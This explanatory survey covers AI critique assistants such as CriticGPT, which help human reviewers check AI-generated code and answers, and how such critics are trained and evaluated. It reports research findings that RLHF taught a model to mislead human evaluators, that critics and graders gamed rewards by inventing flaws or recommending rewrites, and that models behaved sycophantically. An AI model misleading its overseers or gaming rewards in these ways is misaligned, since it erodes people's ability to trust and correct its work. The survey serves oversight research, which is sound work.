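# AI critique assistants for people who check AI-generated work

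## What a critique assistant is and the argument for using one

A critique assistant, or critic, is an AI model that reads a task and another model's answer, then describes what appears to be wrong with the answer. The critique is meant to help a person decide whether the answer is acceptable. The best-known critic is CriticGPT, which OpenAI presented in June 2024. The most common critics today are automated code reviewers, which comment on proposed changes to a program before a programmer accepts them.

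### An example: the file-path check

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the paper on CriticGPT, illustrates the idea with a short programming task. The task comes from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), which tested how securely people program with AI help. It asks for a Python function that opens the file at a path the user supplies, but refuses any file outside a folder named "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer turns both the user's path and the folder's name into full paths, then opens the file if Python's startswith() shows that the first begins with the characters of the second.

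CriticGPT's output quotes the line with startswith() and describes the test as insecure because users could get round it with symbolic links or similarly named directories. Both objections are correct. The path "/safedir_old/passwords.txt" begins with "/safedir", so the function opens a file from a neighbouring folder. GitHub's *Partial path traversal vulnerability*, a help page for the company's code scanner, describes the same fault in Java programs. A symbolic link is a disk entry that points to another location, so a link inside "/safedir" can lead to a file anywhere on the machine even though the link's own path begins with "/safedir".

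CriticGPT's suggested fix is weaker than its criticism. The tool recommends commonpath(), which compares whole folder names instead of single characters, "or a more robust method". According to Python's *os.path* documentation, commonpath() is the safe way to find a shared path. But ChatGPT's code gets its full paths from abspath(), which only tidies the text of a path. Following symbolic links to their destination requires another function, realpath(). OpenStack's *Restrict path access to prevent path traversal*, a security guideline from an open-source cloud project, uses realpath() and commonpath() together. A reviewer who only pasted in commonpath() would have fixed the character-by-character comparison but not the symbolic link problem.

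In this example, ChatGPT is the author model, meaning the system whose output needs checking, and CriticGPT is the critic. The reviewer is the human who makes the final judgment, here a contractor OpenAI pays to assess ChatGPT's answers. The critic receives the task and the answer and returns a critique, usually several complaints, each attached to a quoted passage. The reviewer reads the task, the answer and the critique, keeps or rejects each complaint, adds any that are missing and gives a verdict on the answer.

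A programmer's verdict determines whether a change enters the shared code, while a contractor's verdict becomes training data. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's later code reviewer, which handled more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside the company in October 2025. Unlike CriticGPT, it can search the whole code base and run programs.

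### Human ratings and scalable oversight

That training data is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI built CriticGPT for. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version with three simultaneous processes. A model produces behaviour, people pick the better of two samples, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The first model is trained to increase the predicted reward. People cannot rate every output during training, so the reward model stands in for them.

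Suppose now that a rater overlooks the startswith() flaw and prefers ChatGPT's answer to a clumsier one that is secure. The reward model learns from this choice that such checks deserve a good score, and training makes them more frequent. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities that are easy to run together:

- R\*, the reward for what the developers really want, such as a correct program;
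- R^human, the rating that a person gives under time pressure;
- R^train, the automatic imitation of those ratings that training uses.

Training optimizes only R^train. An error that raters regularly miss lowers R\* but not R^human, so it doesn't lower R^train either.

Wen and colleagues trained a small coding model with RLHF and asked ten engineering and computer science students to judge its programs, with ten minutes for each. After RLHF, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs, though correctness had barely improved, and the share of wrong verdicts rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The reward came from a simulated rater, which approved programs that passed the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. This simulation is cruder than a real rater, but a parallel experiment on reading comprehension, using reward models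 trained on human judgements, found the same pattern.

Checking AI-generated work gets harder as models improve. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) notes that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its remaining mistakes become subtler and harder for raters to spot. Scalable oversight is the name for methods that use AI to help people judge work they could not judge well alone. Some researchers prefer "amplified oversight", and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) treats the two terms as equivalent.

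Definitions differ on what the difficulty is. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, include any task that people find hard to evaluate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, refer to evaluators who must verify models more capable than themselves. In her talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Maja Trębacz, one of CriticGPT's developers, focuses more on how people's ability to verify code can grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it. The file-path example meets the first definition but probably not the second. A contractor without security training might well miss the flaw, but a security specialist would see it unaided.

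### How a critic differs from related systems

An example from Saunders and colleagues shows how a critique assistant differs from other systems that check AI output. A user posts a story about a quiet king and asks for a summary of its setting. The model answers that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom, but it is set in the video game Minecraft. A critique assistant writes a sentence telling the reviewer that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game.

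An AI judge that gives only a score, or a yes or no, would just mark the same answer as flawed. The reviewer can follow or ignore this verdict, but has no explanation to check.

A model that corrects itself produces a new summary that includes Minecraft. The aim is a better answer, and no human needs to read any critique the model writes along the way. A critic aims to improve the reviewer's judgement of the answer, and may leave the answer itself unchanged. The difference lies in how the critique is used, and the same text can serve either purpose. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses critiques from weaker models to train a stronger one, with no reviewer in between.

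In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, often over several rounds, and each can attack the other's claims. A critic usually writes only once, and only against the answer, so only the reviewer can notice when a complaint is wrong. McAleese and colleagues accept that a single critique may be substantially weaker than a multi-round debate.

### Terms for errors and complaints

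Recall is the share of real errors that a critic or reviewer reports. If a program contains four errors and the critic reports three of them, recall is 75%.

Precision is the share of complaints that are true. If that same critique makes five complaints and three are true, its precision is 60%.

A false complaint, which McAleese and colleagues call a hallucinated bug, describes a problem that does not exist. They show a critique of an encryption function that objects that the code loads its library under a risky name and discards the tag a recipient could use to detect tampering. They say that at least one of these objections is hallucinated, but not which. Perry and colleagues' grading scheme treats the missing tag as a real fault, so the complaint about the name is probably the false one.

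A nitpick is true but too minor to matter. A longer version of CriticGPT's "/safedir" critique also includes the complaint that the function opens files only for reading, though the task did not require writing. Precision does not measure this weakness, because a critic that wrote only nitpicks would score 100%.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid without checking its output enough. In Perry and colleagues' study, one participant asked an AI assistant for the "/safedir" function, received one that checked only how the path began, and used it unchanged. Explanations do not necessarily prevent this. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw a model's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on items the model got wrong.

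### The argument for critics

The claim in favour of critics is that a reviewer who has one will let fewer errors through than a reviewer who works alone. It rests on four premises:

1. The critic finds errors that the reviewer would miss.
2. Checking a stated complaint is easier than finding the error.
3. The reviewer still looks for what the critic missed.
4. The critic does not fail on the same errors as the author model.

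A critic that finds only errors the reviewer would have found anyway may save time, but it cannot make the verdict more accurate. High overall recall therefore doesn't prove that a critic is useful, because the recall that matters is on errors the reviewer misses. Suppose there are 100 errors, of which the reviewer alone finds 60 and the critic finds 50. If the critic's 50 are all among the reviewer's 60, the two together still find 60. If the critic is just as likely to catch an error the reviewer misses as any other, it finds 20 of the 40 missed errors, bringing the total to 80.

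These calculations assume that the reviewer can recognise a true complaint when shown one. Saunders and colleagues defend this by saying that "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs", and compare it with the gap in complexity theory between checking a solution and finding one. For example, once the startswith() complaint mentions similarly named folders, the reviewer can create "/safedir_old", put a file in it and see whether the function opens it. The test takes a minute, but thinking of it requires knowing about the flaw. When complaints are hard to check, the reviewer has to trust or ignore them, and false complaints then affect the verdict along with true ones. Even true complaints may not be worth the time needed to check them, and Trębacz and colleagues count that time as a drawback of every comment their system makes.

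In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) argues that for coding agents, AI systems that carry out whole programming jobs, producing a complex solution has become easy and verifying it reliably is now harder, the reverse of the old intuition. This argument concerns entire solutions, where the checker must establish that the program does what its user wanted, and users seldom state that in full. A reviewer checking a complaint only has to decide whether a particular line fails in a particular way. The premise that complaints are easier to check than programs can therefore hold even if the Qwen Team is right, and their argument if anything makes help for reviewers more urgent. The premise is weaker for errors spread over many parts of a program, because a complaint about one may take nearly as much work to check as the program itself. McAleese and colleagues did not investigate such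 errors.

The reviewer's own search matters because every critic misses some errors. In the invented case above, a reviewer who checks the complaints and then stops will find at most 50 errors, ten fewer than they would find without a critic. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams using their own product could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Reviewers are probably also tempted to stop after checking the complaints because going through a short list feels like a review and is much less work than reading the code unaided.

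Finally, the critic and the author model are often closely related. CriticGPT and the versions of ChatGPT in McAleese and colleagues' study started from the same partly trained network, and OpenAI's later code reviewer and code generator are one model trained on two tasks. Saunders and colleagues, who also trained a single model to answer and to critique, see an advantage in this, because the critic should know about any mistake that the author model in some sense "knows about". But a gap in knowledge that caused an error may also keep the critic from reporting it. If that happens regularly, the errors that survive review will be those typical of the author model, because the critic won't have flagged them for the reviewer. RLHF would then repeatedly reward those errors. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that critics may introduce new and consistent biases into the ratings.

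Researchers can easily overlook a failure of this last premise in experiments. To know what there is to find, they often test critics on errors that people inserted into answers on purpose. A critic may catch most of these errors, including many that reviewers miss, and still fail to detect the mistakes that the author model makes by itself. A reviewer who stops searching and relies on the critic loses almost all chance of finding those mistakes.

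## How models are trained to write critiques

In 2022 OpenAI trained critics to imitate critiques that people had written. In 2024 it had people rate CriticGPT's critiques and trained the model to write ones that would be rated higher. Since 2025 several research groups have replaced human raters with a reward for critiques that another model can use to correct an answer. None of these methods directly measures whether a critique helps a person judge the work more accurately, which is its purpose.

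### Imitating human critiques

Saunders and colleagues worked mainly with summaries. Contractors read a passage, such as a short story, a Wikipedia article or a news report, and wrote questions about particular aspects of it. One model learned to answer the questions and to perform five related tasks:

| Task | What the model receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | a question about a passage | an answer |
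| Judging an answer | question and answer | yes or no: does the answer contain flaws? |
| Critiquing | question and answer | a critique |
| Judging a critique | question, answer and critique | yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? |
| Revising with a critique | question, answer and critique | a new answer that deals with the critique |
| Revising without a critique | question and answer | a better answer |

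Most of these tasks need a model's output, so the team collected data in rounds. Contractors first wrote questions and answers. A model trained on these wrote answers for contractors to criticise, and a later model wrote 8 to 16 critiques of each answer for contractors to judge. For summaries alone, the final training set had about 15,300 critiques, 31,300 judgements of answers and 41,700 judgements of critiques. Each critique made a single complaint, and the instructions ruled out vague ones such as "This answer could be better".

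The training method was supervised fine-tuning. The model reads the passage, the question and the answer, and learns to predict what the contractor wrote next. That text begins with "Yes" if the contractor found a flaw, and the critique follows. The trained model's probability of "Yes" can therefore serve as a judgement of the answer before any critique exists:

score = Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No])

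A second score of the same form estimates whether a critique is valid and helpful.

A model trained to imitate contractors' critiques also learns to miss the flaws they missed. If a contractor wrote no critique, the team treated the answer as flawless, so the model was trained to answer "No" even when the contractor had overlooked a flaw. Saunders and colleagues accept that their model is unlikely to write a critique that no contractor would have written. Contractors also accepted nitpicks as helpful. In one randomly chosen sample, the model critiqued a summary of why Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, called for a more limited view of human rights. All five critiques were about the misspelling of "principles" as "principals", and a contractor marked three of them helpful.

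### The gap between judging and critiquing

A model may give a high probability that an answer is flawed and then write a critique that misses the flaw. To find out how often this happens, Saunders and colleagues used two methods to choose between two answers that the model had written to the same question. The first method picked the answer with the lower probability of a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person decided whether each critique was valid and how severe the flaw was, and the answer with the less severe flaw won. The team then compared the quality of the chosen answers. If the first method picks better answers, the model's probabilities must reflect something that its critiques leave out.

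The measured differences are small because of how the comparison is set up. A method picks one of two answers, and its pick is compared with one of the same two answers drawn at random. Half the time both are the same answer, which counts as a tie, or half a win. A perfect method wins the rest of the time, so its win rate is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 75%. Picking at random gives 50%, and every real method falls between the two.

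Judgements were more accurate than critiques on summaries, and the gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. Judgements also did better on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, and a critique names a clause that fails. Critiques did better on adding six-digit numbers and on reading-comprehension exams. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to a check that only critiques receive. A person, or a program for the puzzles, compares each critique with the truth, so the model can offer a complaint even if it rates the complaint as unlikely to be right.

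The gap on summaries may be partly harmless, because a model could recognise a careless contractor's writing style and rate the answer lower without having a particular flaw to report. But the gap also appeared on 3-SAT, where there is no writing style to recognise. Showing the person eight critiques of each summary instead of one improved their choices, though these still seemed to be worse than choices based on the model's own judgement.

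If a flaw affects a critic's judgement but its critique doesn't mention the flaw, the reviewer doesn't learn of it. RLHF does nothing to discourage this omission, as with any error that raters miss. Saunders and colleagues also describe a case in which critiques could catch a flaw that judgements miss. Suppose everyone who labels code is unaware of a common security hole. A model trained on their labels will call code with that hole safe. A model trained to predict whether people would accept a critique might still point out the hole, because people could confirm it after reading about it. A critic trained only to imitate human critiques has no training signal for finding such a hole, which is a good reason to train on ratings.

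### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT with RLHF, much as OpenAI had trained ChatGPT, but added a first stage that they call tampering. For most of the training data, the steps were these:

1. A contractor takes a program that ChatGPT wrote and edits it to insert subtle errors. For each error the contractor writes a description, as if they had found it in code review.
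2. The contractor has an existing critic review the program three times and checks that it misses the error at least once.
3. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered program. Three come from models, and the fourth consists of the contractor's own descriptions. Seven-point scales cover whether the critique mentions each inserted error, whether it misses other severe problems, whether it contains a nitpick or a false complaint, how concise it is and how good it is overall.
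4. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings.
5. The critic writes further critiques, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts it so that critiques with a high predicted ranking become more likely.

OpenAI did not strictly enforce the one-in-three rule, but the rule still made the errors noticeably harder for both researchers and critics to find. The company also replaced the critic twice during the project, so contractors later had to get errors past an early CriticGPT, not only ChatGPT. The rule probably has another benefit, because when a critic finds an error in only some samples, its critiques differ on exactly the point the contractor should reward.

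To measure the effect of this training, McAleese and colleagues trained models of several sizes and found that larger ones missed inserted errors less often. They extended the trend for ordinary ChatGPT models and estimated that matching CriticGPT would take about 30 times as much pre-training compute, the computation used in a model's first and largest phase of training. They call this estimate naive because it extends the trend well beyond the models they measured. It also covers only inserted errors, which CriticGPT, unlike ChatGPT, had been trained to find.

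### Why inserted errors made better training data

McAleese and colleagues give four reasons not to rely on contractors' rankings of critiques of unaltered ChatGPT answers. Many of these answers contain no severe error, leaving little to criticize. Contractors may overlook important errors that the critiques also miss. They may be unable to check a complaint about an obscure feature of the programming language. Style also affects which critique they prefer. When an error has been inserted, the contractor knows at least one thing that a good critique must mention.

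How often the contractors agreed with one another fits this explanation. Two contractors who compared the same pair of critiques often disagreed about which was better when the program was a low-rated answer from ChatGPT's training data. They agreed much more often when the program had an inserted error and a description of the error was shown beside it. OpenAI also trained critics on comparisons that involved no inserted errors. These critics were far worse at finding both inserted errors and errors that ChatGPT had made itself, though GPT-4 scored that test in place of human raters, and OpenAI did not repeat it with people. OpenAI suspects that the contractors' disagreements produced a poorer reward model.

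McAleese and colleagues wanted to rule out the possibility that inserted errors were easy to spot from signs such as clumsy edits. They trained separate classifiers to detect whether someone had tampered with a program, and small models could barely do it. The results also complicated the 2022 finding of a gap. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still described the inserted error around 54% of the time, so a yes-or-no classifier's performance is not an upper limit on what a critic can find.

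To compare the inserted errors with natural ones, OpenAI used programs that an earlier contractor had rated poorly and identified a clear fault in. The natural errors were less severe on average and easier for people to find, as expected given that a person had already found each one. Neither set includes natural errors that nobody noticed, which are the ones where a critic is needed most.

Training mostly on inserted errors also taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rarer among them, McAleese and colleagues report. CriticGPT compares better with ChatGPT on inserted errors than on natural ones, and before the search procedure described below was added, its critiques of natural errors could be less complete than ChatGPT's. This is partly because ChatGPT was trained for longer. CriticGPT found more of the natural errors than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of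 training, and a larger share of its complaints were true. The researchers suggest having models insert the errors in future, because these would probably be more like a model's own mistakes.

### What human ratings reward

The reward model in step 4 learns only the overall ranking. OpenAI told contractors to prefer critiques that were accurate, complete, concise and free of nitpicks, but a false complaint lowers a critique's ranking only if the contractor recognises it as false. If a critique names the inserted error and adds two confident claims about an unfamiliar library, the contractor can check the first complaint against a written description but has nothing comparable for the other two. Contractors likewise agreed much more on whether a critique mentioned the known error than on whether it was complete or contained nitpicks.

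CriticGPT's training therefore probably penalized missed errors more strictly than plausible but invented ones. Training on ratings may make critiques more convincing without making them much more accurate, as happened with the programs in Wen and colleagues' study. Saunders and colleagues had already warned that raters may be unable to tell a misleading critique of a good answer from a good critique of a bad one. This effect did not cancel out the benefit of training, since CriticGPT makes fewer false complaints than ChatGPT, but it still makes them at a high rate.

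Contractors also typically rated the critiques made from their own descriptions higher than independent raters did, although they occasionally preferred a model's critique.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

A longer critique finds more errors but usually contains more false complaints and nitpicks. To choose a balance without training a new model for each setting, OpenAI added a search method, Force Sampling Beam Search, that runs when the model is used. The search depends on CriticGPT's format, in which each comment follows a quotation from the program.

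The search starts by adding the marker that opens a quotation to an empty critique. The model must now quote some part of the program and comment on it, even if it would otherwise have stopped. It writes four continuations, the reward model scores them, and the two best go forward. The search then removes each one's ending, adds the opening marker again and has the model write four continuations of each. This happens for four rounds in total. The first round produces 4 critiques and each of the other three produces 2 × 4 = 8, which gives

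4 × [2 × (4 − 1) + 1] = 28 critiques.

All 28 remain candidates, including the short ones from the first round. The winner is the critique with the highest value of

`rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × num_highlights`

where rm_score is the reward model's score and num_highlights is the number of quoted passages. LENGTH_MODIFIER sets how much each extra quotation is worth. Suppose one critique has two quotations and a score of 1.0, and another has five quotations and a score of 0.4. With a modifier of 0.1 the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, and the short critique wins. With 0.3 they are 1.6 and 1.9, and the long one wins. McAleese and colleagues tried four values, which gave CriticGPT an average of two, three, four or five quotations, and used four quotations as the standard setting.

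The reward model discourages padding, because a weak fifth complaint should lower rm_score by more than the bonus adds. However, if it overrates one kind of confident but false complaint, choosing the best of 28 will also select for that complaint. Search also didn't replace training. When the team ran the same procedure on ChatGPT with the same reward model, its critiques became more complete but never reached the low rates of false complaints and nitpicks that CriticGPT could reach.

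### Rewarding a critique by the revision it produces

Tests can show whether a program works, so training a critic of programs does not have to rely on human opinion. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic on 18,820 programming-contest problems without any human ratings. An author model writes a program, and the critic responds with an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. The author model, which does not change during training, then uses the critique to rewrite its program. The critique earns a reward of 1 if the new version passes every test and 0 otherwise.

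Very few critiques of programs written for hard problems lead to a working program, so at first the critic would rarely receive a reward. The researchers therefore began with supervised fine-tuning. They ran each program, gave a model the results as a hint and had it write a critique. Then they removed the hint and trained the critic to produce the same critique from the program alone.

Reinforcement learning followed. For one program the critic writes a group of critiques, and the training compares each reward R with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

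A = (R − μ) / σ

If two critiques out of eight lead to a passing program, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43. The two successful critiques get an advantage A of about +1.7 and become more likely, while the other six get about −0.6 and become less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that program.

On CodeContests, a set of difficult contest problems, the author model solved 7.88% of problems on its first attempt. Revising with the untrained critic's feedback raised this to 8.36%, and fine-tuning the critic did not improve on that. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 11.76%, the same as for an untrained critic that could see the test results. Xie and colleagues also counted the working programs that revision broke, which fell from 3.03% of all programs after fine-tuning to 0.85% after reinforcement learning.

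Under this reward, a critique gains nothing by merely sounding right to a person, but it doesn't have to be true either. The researchers' hint for a program that failed completely was to recommend starting again from scratch, and a critique that does so can earn full reward without naming a fault. The trained critic led to larger rewrites, with revised programs having a mean similarity of 0.31 to the originals, compared with 0.48 when the untrained model criticised itself. On another benchmark, 16.6% of the revised programs ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of first attempts, though more of the revised programs passed overall. A reviewer who has to decide whether the existing program is acceptable learns little from advice to replace it.

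The reward also depends on the author model's abilities. The critic gets no reward for a correct complaint if the author model can't make the repair, and no penalty for a false complaint that the author model ignores. Nor does the reward reflect problems that the tests don't cover. In the "/safedir" example, the critic would get no reward for pointing out a symbolic link if the tests never tried one. Tests and other automatic checkers also make mistakes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), a study of such checkers, notes that rejecting a correct answer penalises a model for behaviour that deserves a reward. In critic training, the penalty would fall on the critique that led to the answer.

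*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* addresses part of this problem in how it selects critiques for training. A critique must lead to a correct revision and pass a separate check that it is relevant and useful as guidance. The paper adds this check because a correct revision can follow a critique that is vague or unrelated to the improvement.

### Critics that complain too little or too much

A critic also has to recognise when there is nothing to correct. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, compared three rewards based on revisions, using school mathematics problems:

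| First answer → revised answer | Correctness of the revision | Change in correctness | Bonus for corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The rewards for correctness and for change in correctness both made critics too cautious. They seldom turned right answers wrong, but they corrected few wrong ones. This similarity is expected because, for any given first answer, the two rewards differ only by an amount that the critique cannot influence. Critics trained with the bonus for corrections fixed more wrong answers but kept turning right ones wrong.

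To see why, suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong and the critic can't tell which, so it must object to all of them or none. If it objects to all of them, the author model corrects 6 of the wrong answers and spoils 21 of the 70 right ones. Under the first reward, the critic earns 70 points for staying silent and 49 + 6 = 55 for objecting. With the bonus for corrections, it earns 70 × 0.2 = 14 for staying silent and 49 × 0.2 + 6 = 15.8 for objecting. Neither policy requires the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the experiments, each of the three rewards improved the critic's verdicts on one kind of answer, right or wrong, and made them worse on the other.

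Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 if not. The second rewards a correct revision, adds 0.2 for a correct verdict, and penalises the critic for moving far from its first-stage behaviour. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a small author model answered 36.9% correctly by itself. It reached 44.2% with a critic trained only by imitation, 46.1% with one trained by Xie and colleagues' method, and 48.6% with the two-stage critic. The critics differed more in how often their verdicts were correct, at 66.5%, 69.3% and 82.8% respectively. When the researchers removed the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage, the two-stage critic's figure fell to 77.7%.

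These revision scores understate how much correct verdicts matter to a human reviewer. The model that wrote an answer can leave it unchanged when a critique wrongly faults it, but a reviewer may have to spend time checking every false alarm.

Later work has used both parts of the reward. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) trains a critic of generated web pages in the same order. Browser checks establish which of the user's requirements a page meets, and the critic's diagnosis must agree with these checks before its effect on revisions counts. The first reward gives equal weight to met and unmet requirements, so that a critic cannot score well by always giving the more common verdict. *ReCrit* (2026) rewards changes in correctness on science questions and treats a right answer that becomes wrong after criticism as sycophancy, meaning that the model accepted an objection it should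 have rejected. *ProCrit* (2026), which concerns sarcasm in posts that combine pictures and text, neither rewards nor penalizes feedback that brings no observable improvement, to stop the critic from learning to make generic remarks.

### Checking the complaints themselves

A model can reach a correct verdict and still invent the reasons for it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes this problem in a model that grades mathematical proofs. Training rewarded the grader for predicting the score that experts had given each proof, so it could get the full reward on a flawed proof while listing flaws that did not exist. The developers trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws are real and justify the score, and they added its assessment to the grader's reward. This is the first reward in the sequence that directly penalises invented flaws even when the verdict is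 correct. However, the meta-verifier is another model whose mistakes the grader can learn to exploit.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) instead compares the critic's complaints with a list of errors marked by experts. The experts mark the first fatal error in a proof and any errors that the proof could recover from. A grading model matches the complaints to the list and notes false ones, and the result serves as the training reward. Complaints about steps after the first fatal error don't count as false, presumably because few of those steps can be called definitely right or wrong. The expert list serves the same purpose as the contractors' descriptions in CriticGPT's training, but it covers natural errors rather than inserted ones. Expert marking is expensive, and the critic may be penalized for pointing out a real error that the experts missed.

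All of these rewards leave out the person who reads the critique. The closest substitute is an AI judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies training in which AI models supply the feedback, and in one experiment it trains a critic against a fixed author model in two ways. One rewards the critic for reaching the correct verdict itself, and the other rewards it for convincing an AI judge of the correct verdict. The critic trained the second way improved, but slowly. The paper suggests that the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or may have changed its initial verdict too rarely. This reward counts persuasion only when the judge is persuaded of the correct verdict, which a human rating of the critique cannot guarantee. However, it requires known answers, and a person may not be able to check an argument that convinces an AI judge.

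Once a product is in daily use, its developers can observe what people do with its critiques. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's work on its later code reviewer, reports that programmers inside the company changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. A training reward based on such changes would reflect whether a person found a comment worth acting on. However, it would treat a renamed variable the same as a repaired security hole and give no credit for a correct warning that the programmer wrongly dismissed.

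## False complaints, nitpicks and the trade-off with missed errors

A critic can find more errors by complaining more often, but reviewers then have more complaints to check and reject. The right number of complaints depends on how likely each is to be true, how long it takes to check and how much harm the error would do.

### Complaints that cost time without helping

False complaints often arise because the critic has seen too little of the program. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* gives an example from GitHub, in which a critic warned that an app could crash when a product was missing. A line such as `product.price` fails if `product` is empty, but another file already handled missing products, so the crash could not happen. A reviewer would have to find that file before dismissing the complaint.

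A nitpick is quicker to dismiss than a false complaint. In a review of two Python functions that encrypt and decrypt a string, CriticGPT flagged the line `fernet.encrypt(message.encode())` for not handling a message that isn't a string. That is true, but the task specified a string. The same critique also usefully flagged that the decryption function returns raw bytes instead of text. Anyone can confirm this by encrypting "hello" and decrypting the result, which gives `b"hello"`.

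Exaggerated nitpicks take longer to recognise, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT sometimes exaggerates them. Its longer critique of the "/safedir" function included a warning that printing an error message could expose internal data, and ended with a statement that all the issues listed "must be addressed".

Some true complaints don't help either, because the reviewer can't tell that they are true. The encryption function discards the tag by assigning it to an underscore in the line `c, _ = cipher.encrypt_and_digest(m)`. CriticGPT's complaint about this is correct, but the obvious test doesn't show it, because a message still encrypts and decrypts correctly. The reviewer would have to alter the encrypted text and notice that the program still decrypts it without an error. Someone who doesn't know what the tag is for is unlikely to try that. To them, this complaint looks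 no more credible than the probably false one beside it about the library's name.

OpenAI's rating form had no separate answer for a complaint that a contractor couldn't check. The closest choice on the scale for false complaints was the midpoint, "I'm unsure", so a true complaint of this kind could lower a critique's rating in much the same way as a doubtful one.

### Why longer critiques find more errors and make more false complaints

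Suppose a critic finds six possible errors in a program, with a 90%, 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 10% chance of being real. Whether one is real is independent of the others, and the critic reports the most likely first.

| Complaints reported | True, on average | False, on average | Precision | Chance of at least one false complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 85% | 28% |
| 4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 68% | 83% |
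| 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 50% | over 99% |

Each extra complaint may identify a real error, but it rests on weaker evidence than the earlier ones. Going from four complaints to six adds an average of 0.3 true complaints and 1.7 false ones.

McAleese and colleagues found throughout their project that the more claims a critique made, the more likely it was both to catch a given error and to contain a nitpick or a false complaint. Models that invented more errors also caught more real ones, perhaps because they reported weaker suspicions.

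The last column of the table matters for reading CriticGPT's results because the form asked whether a critique contained at least one nitpick or false complaint. A long critique can therefore do worse than a short one even if the same share of its complaints is true. In the part of the training data that included critiques by people, the models' critiques averaged about 310 tokens (words or parts of words) and the human ones about 126. Contractors' critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and false complaints than CriticGPT's, but length alone probably explains some of the difference.

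### CriticGPT's trade-off curve

McAleese and colleagues could change the length of CriticGPT's critiques without retraining it, by adjusting the length bonus in the search described earlier. They plotted how often raters judged the critiques complete against how often the critiques contained spurious claims, using natural errors that an earlier contractor had found. Settings that made CriticGPT miss fewer serious problems also made it raise more spurious complaints.

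CriticGPT's lead over a similarly trained ChatGPT showed that training can improve the trade-off itself. Contractors working with CriticGPT also achieved a better balance between catching errors and avoiding bad complaints than the model alone did at any setting, because they deleted some of the bad complaints it made.

If both the critic and the contractor miss an error, the critique can still be rated complete, so the curve may make every setting look more thorough than it is.

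McAleese and colleagues say they "do not currently know what balance is optimal" between missed errors and false complaints or nitpicks for improving contractors' work. To find out, OpenAI would have to collect a separate set of human ratings at each setting, train a model on each set and compare the models, which they considered too expensive. No experiment has therefore shown that their standard setting of four quotations per critique leads to better verdicts or better-trained models than two or five.

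### When a complaint is worth showing

Trębacz and colleagues approach the problem one complaint at a time. For OpenAI's later code reviewer, they want complaints with a high value of

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

where C_saved is the cost that catching the error avoids, C_human verification is the cost of checking the complaint, and C_false alarm is the further damage if it is wrong. The value is positive when

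P(correct) > (C_human verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm).

Suppose checking a complaint takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If missing the error would waste an hour later, the complaint is worth showing when its chance of being right is above 15/70, or 21%. If missing it would waste 20 minutes, the chance must be above 50%. If missing it would waste only 4 minutes, the required chance is above 100%, so the complaint isn't worth showing even when it is certainly true. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a spelling mistake in a comment in someone's private research notebook, which would be a nitpick of this kind. The true complaint about the encryption tag has a different problem, which is that it would take a long time to check for anyone without the background.

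With these figures, the critic with six suspicions should report four of them if each error would waste an hour and three if each would waste 20 minutes, so a single setting can't be right for all programs.

OpenAI favoured precision and accepted somewhat lower recall. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people bypass safeguards that are slow or noisy, so high recall doesn't help if programmers switch the reviewer off. They make an exception for the automatic checks used to train a code-writing model, which should catch as many mistakes as possible. False alarms matter less there because no person has to read them. Users can also instruct the product to report only the most certain and serious problems, as many problems as possible, or anything in between.

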